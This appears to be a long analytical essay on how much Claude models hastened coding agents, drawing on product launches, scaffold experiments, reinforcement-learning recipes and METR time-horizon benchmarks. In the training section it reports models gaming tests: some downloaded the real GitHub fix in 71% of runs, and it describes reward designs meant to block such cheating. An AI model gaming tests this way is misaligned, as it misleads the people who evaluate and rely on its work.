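Eleven of these launches came before Claude Code, and eight of those did not involve Claude. At least four companies had built or announced an agent that took on whole programming tasks, and two of them, Cognition and Cosine, had done so with OpenAI's models before Anthropic's main advance of October 2024. This is enough to conclude that somebody else would have thought of coding agents, but not that the agents would have arrived as fast.

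### Whether they worked well enough to spread

None of the eight launches without Claude gave ordinary programmers a dependable agent. Copilot and the original Codex had no loop. Aider and Copilot Workspace came back to the user after each step. AutoGPT ran by itself but not well, and the public could not simply sign up and use Devin, Genie or Jules. Windsurf and Cursor's agent were the first products in the table that ran most of the loop and were open to anyone. Both used Claude, and both launched within about five weeks of the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which programmers nicknamed Sonnet 3.6.

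The people who built these products give Claude much of the credit. In Anthropic's *A conversation with Cursor on building coding agents for professional developers*, Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell says the company began work at the end of 2022 and used other models by default until Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Staff had compared models through offline tests, their own daily use and experiments on users, and were surprised by how much better the new model was. Truell thinks the most important improvement in this line of models was the ability to take on whole tasks instead of answering questions.

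Cognition's experience was similar. In Anthropic's *Building an autonomous AI engineer*, Wu says Cognition merged 3.5 times as many pull requests per week after it started using Sonnet 3.6 internally. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) says Sonnet 3.6 was the first model that could reliably chain tools together, and that for Cognition's first year the models "weren't there yet". Cognition made Devin generally available on 10 December 2024, seven weeks after Sonnet 3.6 came out.

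Anthropic published all three accounts as marketing and chose which customers to interview. The 3.5-fold increase is also not a controlled comparison, since Cognition was improving the rest of Devin at the same time. Cognition has praised other suppliers too. *A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents*, published in September 2024, a month before Sonnet 3.6, reported significant gains from replacing GPT-4o with o1 in parts of a simplified Devin, and Cognition expected further gains from OpenAI's next models. Still, the same review admits that Devin failed most of the time on a task of medium difficulty, setting up a dashboard from a data feed. This fits the later story that something important was still missing, and a company has little reason to invent such a failure in a post advertising its own product.

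A moderate improvement in a model can matter a lot to its users. Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes, and that describing it to an agent and checking the result takes 15. If the agent fails, the programmer does the task by hand anyway. With success rate $p$, the average saving per task in minutes is

$$60p - 15$$

An agent that succeeds 15% of the time wastes an average of six minutes per task. At 33% it saves about five minutes, and at 50% it saves 15, so raising the success rate by half triples the time saved. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o scored about 33% and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 50%. Benchmark success rates do not carry over directly to people's own work, and the two companies used different scaffolds. But if the numbers are roughly right, programmers could reasonably have ignored an agent running on GPT-4o and paid for the same agent running on Claude.

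User numbers support the same conclusion, but only weakly. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, says in the Lenny's Podcast episode *Varun Mohan* that more than a million developers tried the editor in about its first four months. Google's *Jules, our asynchronous coding agent, is now available for everyone* reports that thousands of developers gave Jules, which never used Claude, tens of thousands of tasks during its entire beta. But Jules worked in the background in the cloud, with a free limit of five tasks a day according to TestingCatalog, while Windsurf was a complete editor with autocomplete and many other features. The model may therefore explain only a small part of the difference in use.

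### How replaceable Claude was

But one can argue that other models were close substitutes for Claude, and that the same products would have shipped without it. Windsurf is the best example. In Cognition's *Innovation, not Productivity*, written about a month after the launch, Windsurf's makers list three advances that made their agent possible. Two were internal: a code search system and software that infers what the programmer is trying to do. The third was better reasoning in outside models. They cite both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o as examples, and say they will use whichever model is best for each job. Claude's role in the finished product was also partial. In Anthropic's *Windsurf enables collaborative software development agents with Claude*, a Windsurf employee says that Claude powers "some of the reasoning and planning parts" of Cascade, Windsurf's agent.

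Cursor fits this view less well. According to an early reply in *Does Agent use the selected model*, a thread on the company's forum, only Claude models work in agent mode. An error message quoted in *O1 in composer isn't working after update* lists Anthropic's models and GPT-4o as allowed, and another user there recalls that the agent first worked only with Claude. The notes for the next release include GPT-4o support. So the agent depended on Claude for only its first weeks, at least formally. It is unclear why Cursor started with one supplier. GPT-4o may have handled the tools badly, or a small team may have had time to write instructions for only one family of models.

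A product can also support a second model that isn't as good as the first. By the spring of 2025, Mohan called Sonnet a "really, really good planning model" and GPT-4o "also good", but said Windsurf gave as much of the high-level planning as possible to Sonnet. He was free to choose and paid for the model either way, so that choice is better evidence than praise in a customer interview.

Genie allows a rough estimate of how far a determined company could have got without Claude. If GPT-4o scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified and Genie, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, scored 44%, then Cosine closed about two-thirds of the gap to the updated Claude's 49%, ten weeks before that model existed. This took Cosine most of a year of work on data and special permission from OpenAI to train a long-context model. Larger companies such as GitHub could surely have done the same, but it is harder to say whether they would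 have bothered without Claude as evidence of how much programmers valued a better model.

Moving an agent to another model also takes work. Cognition rebuilt Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and reported that the new version was twice as fast and 12% better on its internal tests. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, took this as proof that models are not interchangeable. Devin's scaffold had to allow for Sonnet 4.5 tracking how much of its context it had used, summarising its work near the limit, and writing notes to itself in files. Wu says that 50 to 70 engineers work on fitting models into Cognition's products, and that the prompts, tool definitions and guardrails change with every switch.

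Switching models therefore takes a lot of engineering work, but it can still be quick. Cognition had the rebuilt Devin ready on the day it announced support for Sonnet 4.5, and Walden Yan, another of its founders, says in the same interview as Wu that the company usually swaps in a clearly better model on the first day. The MIT-hosted AI Agent Index lists Devin's models as variable, including OpenAI's o1. A company that never had access to Claude would have had those engineers fit its product to GPT-4o or o1 instead.

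The strongest substitutes came later. GitHub added OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to Copilot on 14 April 2025 and noted that OpenAI had tuned it on developers' feedback to make fewer unnecessary edits and use tools more consistently, two things an agent badly needs (GitHub, 2025). The editor companies started to train their own models. Windsurf released SWE-1 in May 2025 and pitched it as a match for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at lower cost, according to AlternativeTo's *Windsurf debuts SWE-1 model family for advanced software engineering flows*. Cursor followed with Composer that October, as described in Bloomberg's *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks* (2025). A later version, Composer 2.5, started from the open weights of the Chinese model Kimi 2.5, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* ranks it third, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. By 2026, a company that made an editor could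 come close to the best models without buying from any of the leading American labs, which it could not do in November 2024.

These dates allow a rough estimate of when programmers would have had an agent that any of them could install and that ran most of the loop by itself, had there been no Claude. Suppose every Claude model had vanished in mid-2024 and the other companies had carried on as before. Windsurf could have launched on GPT-4o almost on schedule, and Cursor within weeks, so a mediocre agent would have come hardly any later. For an agent about as good as the ones on Sonnet 3.6, programmers might have waited until Codex CLI in April 2025, nearly five months after Cursor's agent. A well-funded successor to Genie could have shortened that wait.

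The five-month figure assumes that OpenAI would have released Codex CLI in April anyway, which is uncertain because it launched seven weeks after the Claude Code preview. Jules is a clearer case because Google announced it ten weeks before anyone outside Anthropic could use Claude Code. Google promised to open Jules to more developers in early 2025 but didn't do so until late May, so any pressure from Claude Code wasn't enough to keep the project on schedule.

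## Experiments on scaffolds, models and reasoning training

The companies that built agents before late 2024 had the loop, but programmers couldn't rely on their agents. We can't tell from release histories which ingredient was missing, because a new product usually changed the model, the scaffold and the training together. Experiments can separate their effects by changing one and holding the others fixed. The missing ingredient affects our estimate of how much Anthropic sped up the arrival of coding agents, because one that anybody could build in a few weeks would not have delayed them for long.

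### When the scaffold mattered

The best early experiment came from Princeton. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, kept the model fixed and changed only the commands it could use. They thought that the Linux shell, which suits human programmers, was a poor fit for models. Some commands print far too much and others print nothing, and changing a few lines in the middle of a file is awkward. SWE-agent therefore gave the model a small set of its own commands:

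- A search that returns at most 50 results, and otherwise asks for a narrower query.
- A viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time.
- An edit command that replaces a range of lines and displays the result. A syntax checker rejects edits that would break the file and tells the model why.

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.47% of the full SWE-bench. The previous best system without a loop, which retrieved files and had the model write a fix in one attempt, solved 3.8%. On an easier subset of 300 tasks, SWE-agent solved 18% and the same model with a plain shell solved 11%, so the interface alone raised the success rate by nearly two-thirds.

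Yang and colleagues then removed or changed one part at a time. Removing the edit command lowered the score by 7.7 points, and removing the syntax checker lowered it by 3. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines lowered it by 5.3. A search tool that showed matches one by one, as many code editors do, lowered the score by 6 points because the model tended to go through every match until it ran out of budget. Having no special search tool lowered it by only 2.3. One point is only three tasks, so the smaller differences could be luck.

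Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, did worse than GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent, solving 10.46% of the full benchmark. It had done better than GPT-4 Turbo in the system without a loop, by 3.79% to 1.31%. The comparison may be unfair to Claude, because the team designed the interface around GPT-4 Turbo and the limit of $4 per task allowed less work from Claude, the more expensive model. Still, these results show no Anthropic lead in agents only months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out.

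### Simple scaffolds catch up

Other researchers doubted that an agent was needed. *Pairing Matters* (2026), a comparison of six scaffolds, distinguishes those in which the model chooses each action from those in which the software moves the model through fixed stages. Agentless, which a University of Illinois team released in 2024, is a well-known scaffold with fixed stages. The model first picks out suspicious files, then functions, then lines. It then writes several candidate fixes, and the software chooses among them with the help of tests.

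OpenHands, which began as OpenDevin, a volunteer project to build an open version of Devin, instead gives the model a whole sandboxed computer with a shell, an editor and a browser. In 2025, SWE-agent's makers released mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python and has a shell as its only tool. Much the same setup had performed worse than their carefully designed interface a year earlier.

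*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collects scores for these scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores ranged from 33.6% for SWE-agent to 53.6% for a scaffold called PatchPilot, with Agentless and OpenHands in between. Some of these runs may have used the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could account for part of the spread. With Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8% and OpenHands 77.6%. Replacing only the model, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, raised mini-SWE-agent's score by 24 points.

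Simple scaffolds probably caught up because much of the old engineering made up for weaknesses that later models didn't have. More than half of SWE-agent's runs with GPT-4 Turbo contained at least one edit that the syntax checker rejected. A model that rarely writes broken code gains little from a syntax checker, and a model trained to use a shell doesn't need a special search command. By 2025, then, a company with a strong model could have built a decent agent very quickly, but an excellent scaffold would not have made up for a weak model. The good scaffolds were largely the free work of universities and volunteers, so they would have existed without Anthropic.

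### One model in several scaffolds

By 2026 there were much better experiments. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, another open-source agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. The repeats matter because an agent rarely does exactly the same thing twice. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running the same agent again changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%.

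Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On 391 of the remaining tasks, Claude Code was about 2 points ahead of both. Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old version of Claude Code, and its score on the hard tasks stayed within one task of the usual result, so a year of work on Claude Code apparently did not improve its results on this kind of task.

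SWE-bench Verified is now a weak test, but newer tasks give similar results. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, used 80 private or recent tasks and found differences of 1.25 points between a vendor's own scaffold and a neutral one, in opposite directions for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. With so few tasks, the true differences could be several points either way. When METR (2026) resampled its tasks at random, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in a very simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5%.

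The software company Ramp did find that some models need their own scaffold. Three mid-range models lost 9 to 10 points in a generic scaffold, but the strongest models lost almost none. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) reanalyzed these results. The correlation between a model's general ability and its loss is only suggestive, with 13 models and a p-value of 0.051.

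| Test | Model | Vendor's scaffold | Generic scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 hard tasks (Liu and Han) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% | 82% |
| 391 other tasks (Liu and Han) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% |
| 80 private or recent tasks (Arjmandi) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| 80 private or recent tasks (Arjmandi) | GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% |
| Ramp's benchmark (micjm) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.8% | 71.2% |
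| Ramp's benchmark (micjm) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | 73.0% |
| Ramp's benchmark (micjm) | GPT-6.1 Terra | 70.4% | 60.6% |
| Ramp's benchmark (micjm) | Grok 4.7 | 64.4% | 55.4% |

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. In the most extreme cases, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy at a hundredth of the cost. However, most of the scaffolds in their data were built for one benchmark, several of the benchmarks have little to do with fixing code, and nearly every comparison is with a single general-purpose scaffold.

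Public leaderboards also show big gaps between scaffolds. *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a blog post that copies leaderboard entries, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.0% in Claude Code and 81.8% in a scaffold called ForgeCode. Entrants can tune a scaffold to the test, so the gap may be a poor guide to ordinary work. If the gap is real, it counts against the idea that Anthropic's scaffold was special, since five other scaffolds on the list scored higher with Anthropic's own model.

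Scaffolds affect cost. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that pass rates stayed within 8 points of each other while tokens per solved task differed 40-fold. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model, but under 10% more with Claude Opus 5.5. So a good scaffold could have brought mass adoption forward by making agents affordable, even if it did little for capability.

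### Several models in one scaffold

Benchmark scores vary much more between models than between scaffolds. In one benchmark that Liu and Han cite, the scores of twelve models in the same scaffold spanned 16.8 points, while the scores of one model in five scaffolds spanned 4.9. SWE-bench now has a separate ranking in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, also switched to mini-SWE-agent for the terminal tasks in its general Intelligence Index, according to a post archived by The Code. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the updated index. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* treats each pair of model and scaffold as a separate entry, and compares scaffolds by running them with the same model, either GLM-5.3-Flash or GPT-6 Luna.

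Anthropic has a clear lead on a harder test. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran ten models in mini-SWE-agent on 280 chains of 20 requests. Each request builds on the code the agent left after the previous one. An agent completes a chain if the final code passes all the hidden tests.

| Model | Chains completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% |
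| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% |

All ten models had the same scaffold, so Anthropic's lead must come from the model. That lead was also fairly recent, since the older Claude Opus 4.8 came last, 12 points behind GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download. By the end of 2026, several companies could have supplied a better model than one Anthropic had been selling not long before. The test included no Google model and doesn't measure how far behind the others were in 2024.

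### Did Claude gain from training inside Claude Code?

Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude, and that outsiders would struggle to copy the result. They point to the exceptional scores of Claude and Claude Code together on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, but say they can't establish the cause from their data. Some programmers had a similar theory about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they found much clumsier in Cursor than in Claude Code.

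A model trained in one scaffold can score much lower in another. *DCAS* (2026) tested open models that their makers had fine-tuned mostly on recorded runs in OpenHands. One fell from 49.7% in OpenHands to 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent, while the base models, without that fine-tuning, varied far less. *Orchard* (2026), an open training project, found a similar drop, from 53.5 to 57.9% in the scaffold used for training to 19.0 to 28.0% in another. These models had learned one scaffold's format for requests and results as well as how to fix bugs.

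If Anthropic had trained Claude narrowly on Claude Code, we would expect a similar collapse in other scaffolds, but the Claude models in the table don't show one. Perhaps Anthropic trained them in many scaffolds, which isn't hard to do. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained a small open model in one scaffold and raised its score in Codex, a scaffold it hadn't been trained in, from 12.2% to 16.8%. Training the model in three scaffolds, including Codex, raised its Codex score to 32.5%. DeepSeek tested its own model in six families of scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, and reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its abilities carried over well.

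Training in Claude Code could still have made Claude a better agent in every scaffold, though this seems to depend on the training method. In *CoTrace* (2026), a model trained to imitate recorded runs scored 24.7% in mini-SWE-agent and 35.0% in its own scaffold. After reinforcement learning, it scored 36.7% even in mini-SWE-agent. But other labs could also train models in their own scaffolds, and OpenAI trained codex-1, the model behind its cloud agent, with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. The timing also limits how much such training can explain, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before the Claude Code preview.

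### How tests teach a model to fix code

If the model was the scarce part, the next question is how hard it was to train one. The core method is short enough to write down. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, use a fairly standard version. For a bug like the crash in SymPy's `kernS` function, it would go like this:

1. Researchers restore the project to its state before the human fix and collect the tests that a fix must pass, as in SWE-bench.
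2. The model tries to fix the bug several times, say eight, each time in a separate sandbox. Because it picks its words partly at random, the attempts differ. One might give the missing variable a value, while another might merely suppress the error message.
3. Software runs the tests on each result. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise.
4. Software compares each attempt with the others. With $K$ attempts and rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, the advantage of attempt $k$ is its own reward minus the average of the rest:

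$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m \neq k} R_m$$

5. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters slightly. Everything the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and everything in the others less likely.
6. The process repeats with thousands of other bugs.

If two of eight attempts pass, each of those two has an advantage of about 0.86 and each failure has −0.29. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the bug. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, only about 15% of bugs would produce at least one success in eight tries. With a 33% chance, 96% would produce a mix of successes and failures. (Real bugs vary in difficulty, which makes the contrast less sharp.)

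Success rates of 2% and 33% are roughly those of Claude 2 on SWE-bench in 2023 and GPT-4o on the easier Verified set in 2024. This loose comparison suggests that this kind of training became practical sometime between the two, for every lab with a model that strong. In the racing model, the wait for such models is mostly part of the shared date $T_0$, so removing one lab would not have lengthened it much.

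The reward also contains very little information. In one of Cui and colleagues' training runs, the model took about 47 turns per attempt, and a single 0 or 1 at the end doesn't show which turns helped. They improve on this by rerunning the tests in a second sandbox after every edit. The model gets partial credit for an edit that makes a failing test pass, loses some for an edit that breaks something, and gets a little for opening the right file. Breaking a test and then repairing it earns no credit overall, which removes one obvious way to cheat.

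Models can also cheat on tests in other ways. When Liu and Han gave DeepSeek and Qwen models access to the web, the models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of runs, and Liu and Han had to discard the results. Much of the work in this kind of training is preparing tasks with reliable tests and no easy shortcuts. By 2026, one open collection had more than 32,000 tasks from over 3,600 projects.

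### Reasoning models and open recipes

OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and announced o3 in December. Their reported scores on SWE-bench Verified were 48.9% for o1 and 71.7% for o3. OpenAI did not release o3 until April 2025, after the Claude Code preview, but a second lab clearly had a model that was good at fixing bugs before Claude Code could have influenced it.

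In January 2025 DeepSeek made the method widely available by publishing the weights of R1 and a description of its training, which rewarded correct answers to mathematics and programming problems that software could check. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified using the Agentless pipeline, about level with the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from three months earlier. DeepSeek's previous model, V3, had scored 42.0%, so general reasoning training evidently helped somewhat with fixing bugs. DeepSeek said the gain was modest because it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, whose tests take a long time to run.

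Other groups soon trained open models specifically for software tasks.

| Date | Recipe and starting model | Data and method | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | SWE-RL (Meta), Llama 3 70B | Public pull requests; reinforcement learning that rewards similarity to the human fix | 41.0% |
| April 2025 | SWE-smith, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | About 5,000 successful runs by a stronger model; imitation only | 40.2% |
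| July 2025 | DeepSWE, Qwen3 32B | About 4,500 tasks; reinforcement learning on test results only | 42.2% |
| May 2026 | *Orchard*, an open recipe | About 107,000 recorded runs to imitate, then reinforcement learning | 67.5% |

The scores are not strictly comparable. SWE-RL, for example, generated many candidate fixes per bug and chose among them, as Agentless does. It also avoided running any code during training, since comparing a patch with the human one takes much less compute than running tests. But this comparison penalizes correct fixes that look different from the human one.

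For Orchard, imitation alone gave a score of 64.3%. Reinforcement learning added 3.2 points, but it slightly lowered the score on a version of the benchmark with other programming languages. So a lot of the gain came from copying successful runs, which an existing model had to produce first.

SWE-smith trained its model to imitate a stronger one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it is no evidence of what would have happened without Claude. SWE-RL and DeepSWE are better evidence because their models learned from human fixes and test results. Both showed that a small team could train a moderately good bug fixer from a public base model within months of R1, though neither came near the best closed models of the day.

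The open recipes were roughly a year behind Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, scored about 65% in mini-SWE-agent, and Orchard reached 67.5% in the same scaffold in May 2026. A year is probably longer than the world would have waited without Anthropic, because OpenAI and Google had far more computing power than any open project. But the open projects also had advantages they might have lacked without Claude, including better base models each year and the knowledge that the goal was reachable.

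### What a reproduced score leaves out

The open recipes draw on public code. The leading labs also make or buy private tasks, and outsiders don't know the number or quality of these tasks. Two labs could use the same algorithm and get very different agents if one had better tasks. Anthropic's early advantage may therefore have been mostly in data. That kind of advantage takes longer to copy than a scaffold because rivals can't inspect the data.

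Passing tests is also a low standard. METR (2026) asked maintainers of open-source projects whether they would accept fixes that agents had written for SWE-bench tasks. The share they would have accepted was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the automatic tests, adjusted for the maintainers also rejecting about a third of the original human fixes. The acceptance rate also seemed to be rising more slowly than the test scores, though METR considers that result shaky. A lab that caught up on SWE-bench could therefore still have been behind at writing code that maintainers would accept.

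Reliability over long jobs is harder still to judge from ordinary benchmarks. When Cuadron and Gupta gave the agents a single request on top of human-written code, Claude Fable 5 succeeded 95.1% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 96.5% of the time. On chains of 20 requests, their completion rates were 51.5% and 66.7%. Two models with nearly the same benchmark score can thus differ a lot in how much unsupervised work a programmer can give them. The agents rarely noticed their own mistakes, and requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often. Telling the agents that a request had failed, and giving them one chance to repair it, raised the average completion rate from 51% to 59%.

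Nearly all of these experiments also run the agent unsupervised. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay critical of METR's measurements, argues that much of the practical progress in 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex as products rather than from better models. METR's comparison of scaffolds is evidence against this for tasks that an agent does alone, but METR notes that people mostly use the two products interactively, checking the work as it proceeds. None of the tests measures whether a programmer can easily follow what the agent is doing, stop it in time or correct its plan. Anthropic could have been well ahead in these respects without scoring higher on a benchmark, although rivals could see those features as soon as Claude Code was on sale.

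## Benchmark records recalculated without Anthropic's models

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes an agent useful, but they provide a date and a score for nearly every leading model. These are enough to calculate the frontier without Anthropic's models and how far it lags behind the actual one.

The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 matter only for the newest models. We can use two earlier task sets, versions 1.0 and 1.1, for the marks from ten minutes to several hours, which agents first passed between mid-2024 and early 2026.

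Mixing estimates from METR's versions 1.0 and 1.1 would distort the gap between models. The update raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes, but raised Claude Opus 4.5's only from 289 to 320. At a doubling time of four months, the two models are 2.3 months of progress apart on version 1.1. Comparing GPT-5's old estimate with Opus 4.5's new one would give 4.9 months.

### From ten minutes to three hours

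Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists METR's version 1.0 results with release dates. The following record, with and without Claude, is based on that list.

| Mark | First model to pass | First model other than Claude | Delay without Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 84 days |
| 20 minutes | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | The same | None |
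| 40 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 51 days |
| 80 minutes | o3, 16 April 2025 | The same | None |
| 160 minutes | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | The same | None |

The measured delay depends too much on the choice of mark. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39.2 minutes in December 2024, just short of the 40-minute mark. If the mark were 39 minutes, the 51-day delay would disappear.

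A fairer method is to average the delay over all levels, giving each doubling of the horizon the same weight. The horizon rose from 8.6 minutes with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 162 minutes with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a little over four doublings. Claude models were first over about half of that range, and the next company reached the same levels an average of 69 days later. Over the whole range, the average delay without Claude is 34 days.

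More than four-fifths of this delay comes from levels below 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, the average delay is only 11 days. Fithian found that below 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so a small gain in ability can double the measured horizon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's jump from the previous record of 8.6 minutes to 18.7 may therefore have been a fairly modest improvement.

I wouldn't dismiss the early delay, though, because the companies that built agents into editors were choosing their models in just those months.

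### From one hour to sixteen

Version 1.1 is better for longer tasks because it has 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The estimates below for the one- and two-hour marks predate a correction METR made in March 2026.

| Mark | First model to pass | First model other than Claude | Delay without Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 51 days |
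| 2 hours | o3, 16 April 2025 | The same | None |
| 4 hours | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 17 days |
| 6 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, early February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, later that month | About two weeks |
| 12 hours | Not settled | Not settled | Unknown |
| 16 hours | Not settled | Not settled | Unknown |

The first two rows are very close calls. METR's main estimates were 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 121 for o3, but its separate comparison on the same tasks gave 57 and 119. On those lower figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls just short of one hour and o3 just short of two. That would make o3 the first model to reach one hour and GPT-5 the first to reach two, in August, so removing Claude would delay neither milestone. Claude's four-hour record is more secure. The March correction reduced estimates by at most 20%, and a reduction that large would still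 leave Opus 4.5 above 250 minutes.

The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes, one minute short of the 12-hour mark. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It also listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as recent models without an estimate, and cautioned against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. Missing estimates can be mistaken for differences between companies.

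### Two weeks or four months

The delay at the six-hour mark is short partly because six hours was an easy target for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was almost twice that. To find how long the other companies would have needed for 12 hours, we can convert the ratio of the horizons into time with the formula from the two-lab example. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a horizon of about 6.4 hours. With a doubling time of four months, the distance from there to 12 hours is

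$$4 \times \log_2\left(\frac{12}{6.4}\right) \approx 3.6 \text{ months}$$

Without Opus 4.6, a six-hour agent would have arrived two weeks later, with Gemini. A 12-hour agent would have arrived about four months later, if rivals had kept to this trend and not jumped ahead of it.

The doubling time is also uncertain. METR's version 1.1 gives 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for models since 2024. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, gives 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. With doubling times from 2.9 to 5.1 months, the 3.6-month estimate ranges from 2.6 to 4.6 months.

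The uncertainty in the horizon itself is much larger. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. If we hold Gemini at 6.4 hours, Claude would be about a month behind at the bottom of this interval and more than 13 months ahead at the top.

### Errors that cancel out

That range is too pessimistic because the two models attempted the same tasks. If METR overestimated how long humans need for the longest tasks, it probably overestimated both horizons, and their ratio changes much less than either horizon does.

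*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this kind of error. METR calculates a task's length from the people who finished it and ignores those who failed. Including the failures raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may have had stronger programmers attempt the harder tasks, though, which could distort the trend as well as the horizons.

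Errors that affect one model more than another don't cancel when the models are compared. In March 2026, METR recalculated the horizons using only the tasks it had never published. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is generally strong at making programs faster or better. Still, if Gemini's horizon stayed at 6.4 hours on the private tasks, Claude's lead would shrink from 3.6 months to about three weeks, which would mean that most of the lead came from a handful of tasks.

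The shape of the fitted curve can also give a model a longer horizon because it failed some easy tasks. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, METR's method would have lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9. Its few failures on those tasks make the curve shallower, so the curve falls to a 50% success rate at a longer task length. Reasonable alternative curves lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

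The shorter marks have a different weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 were. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could have improved its result by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. Different results on two or three tasks could change which company passed a mark first.

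A broader objection is that the horizons have little to do with real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google reported about their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If benchmarks overstated two companies' horizons by the same factor, the ratio between them would not change. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmarks suggested. If so, horizons for real work take longer to double, and the same ratio means a longer lead. With a doubling time of eight months, a company with a 12-hour horizon would be more than seven months ahead of one with a 6.4-hour horizon.

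Benchmark noise gives little reason to think the delay was very long. This objection gives more reason, but it is hard to judge because Anthropic had not published similarly detailed data.

### SWE-bench Verified, by announcement and by release

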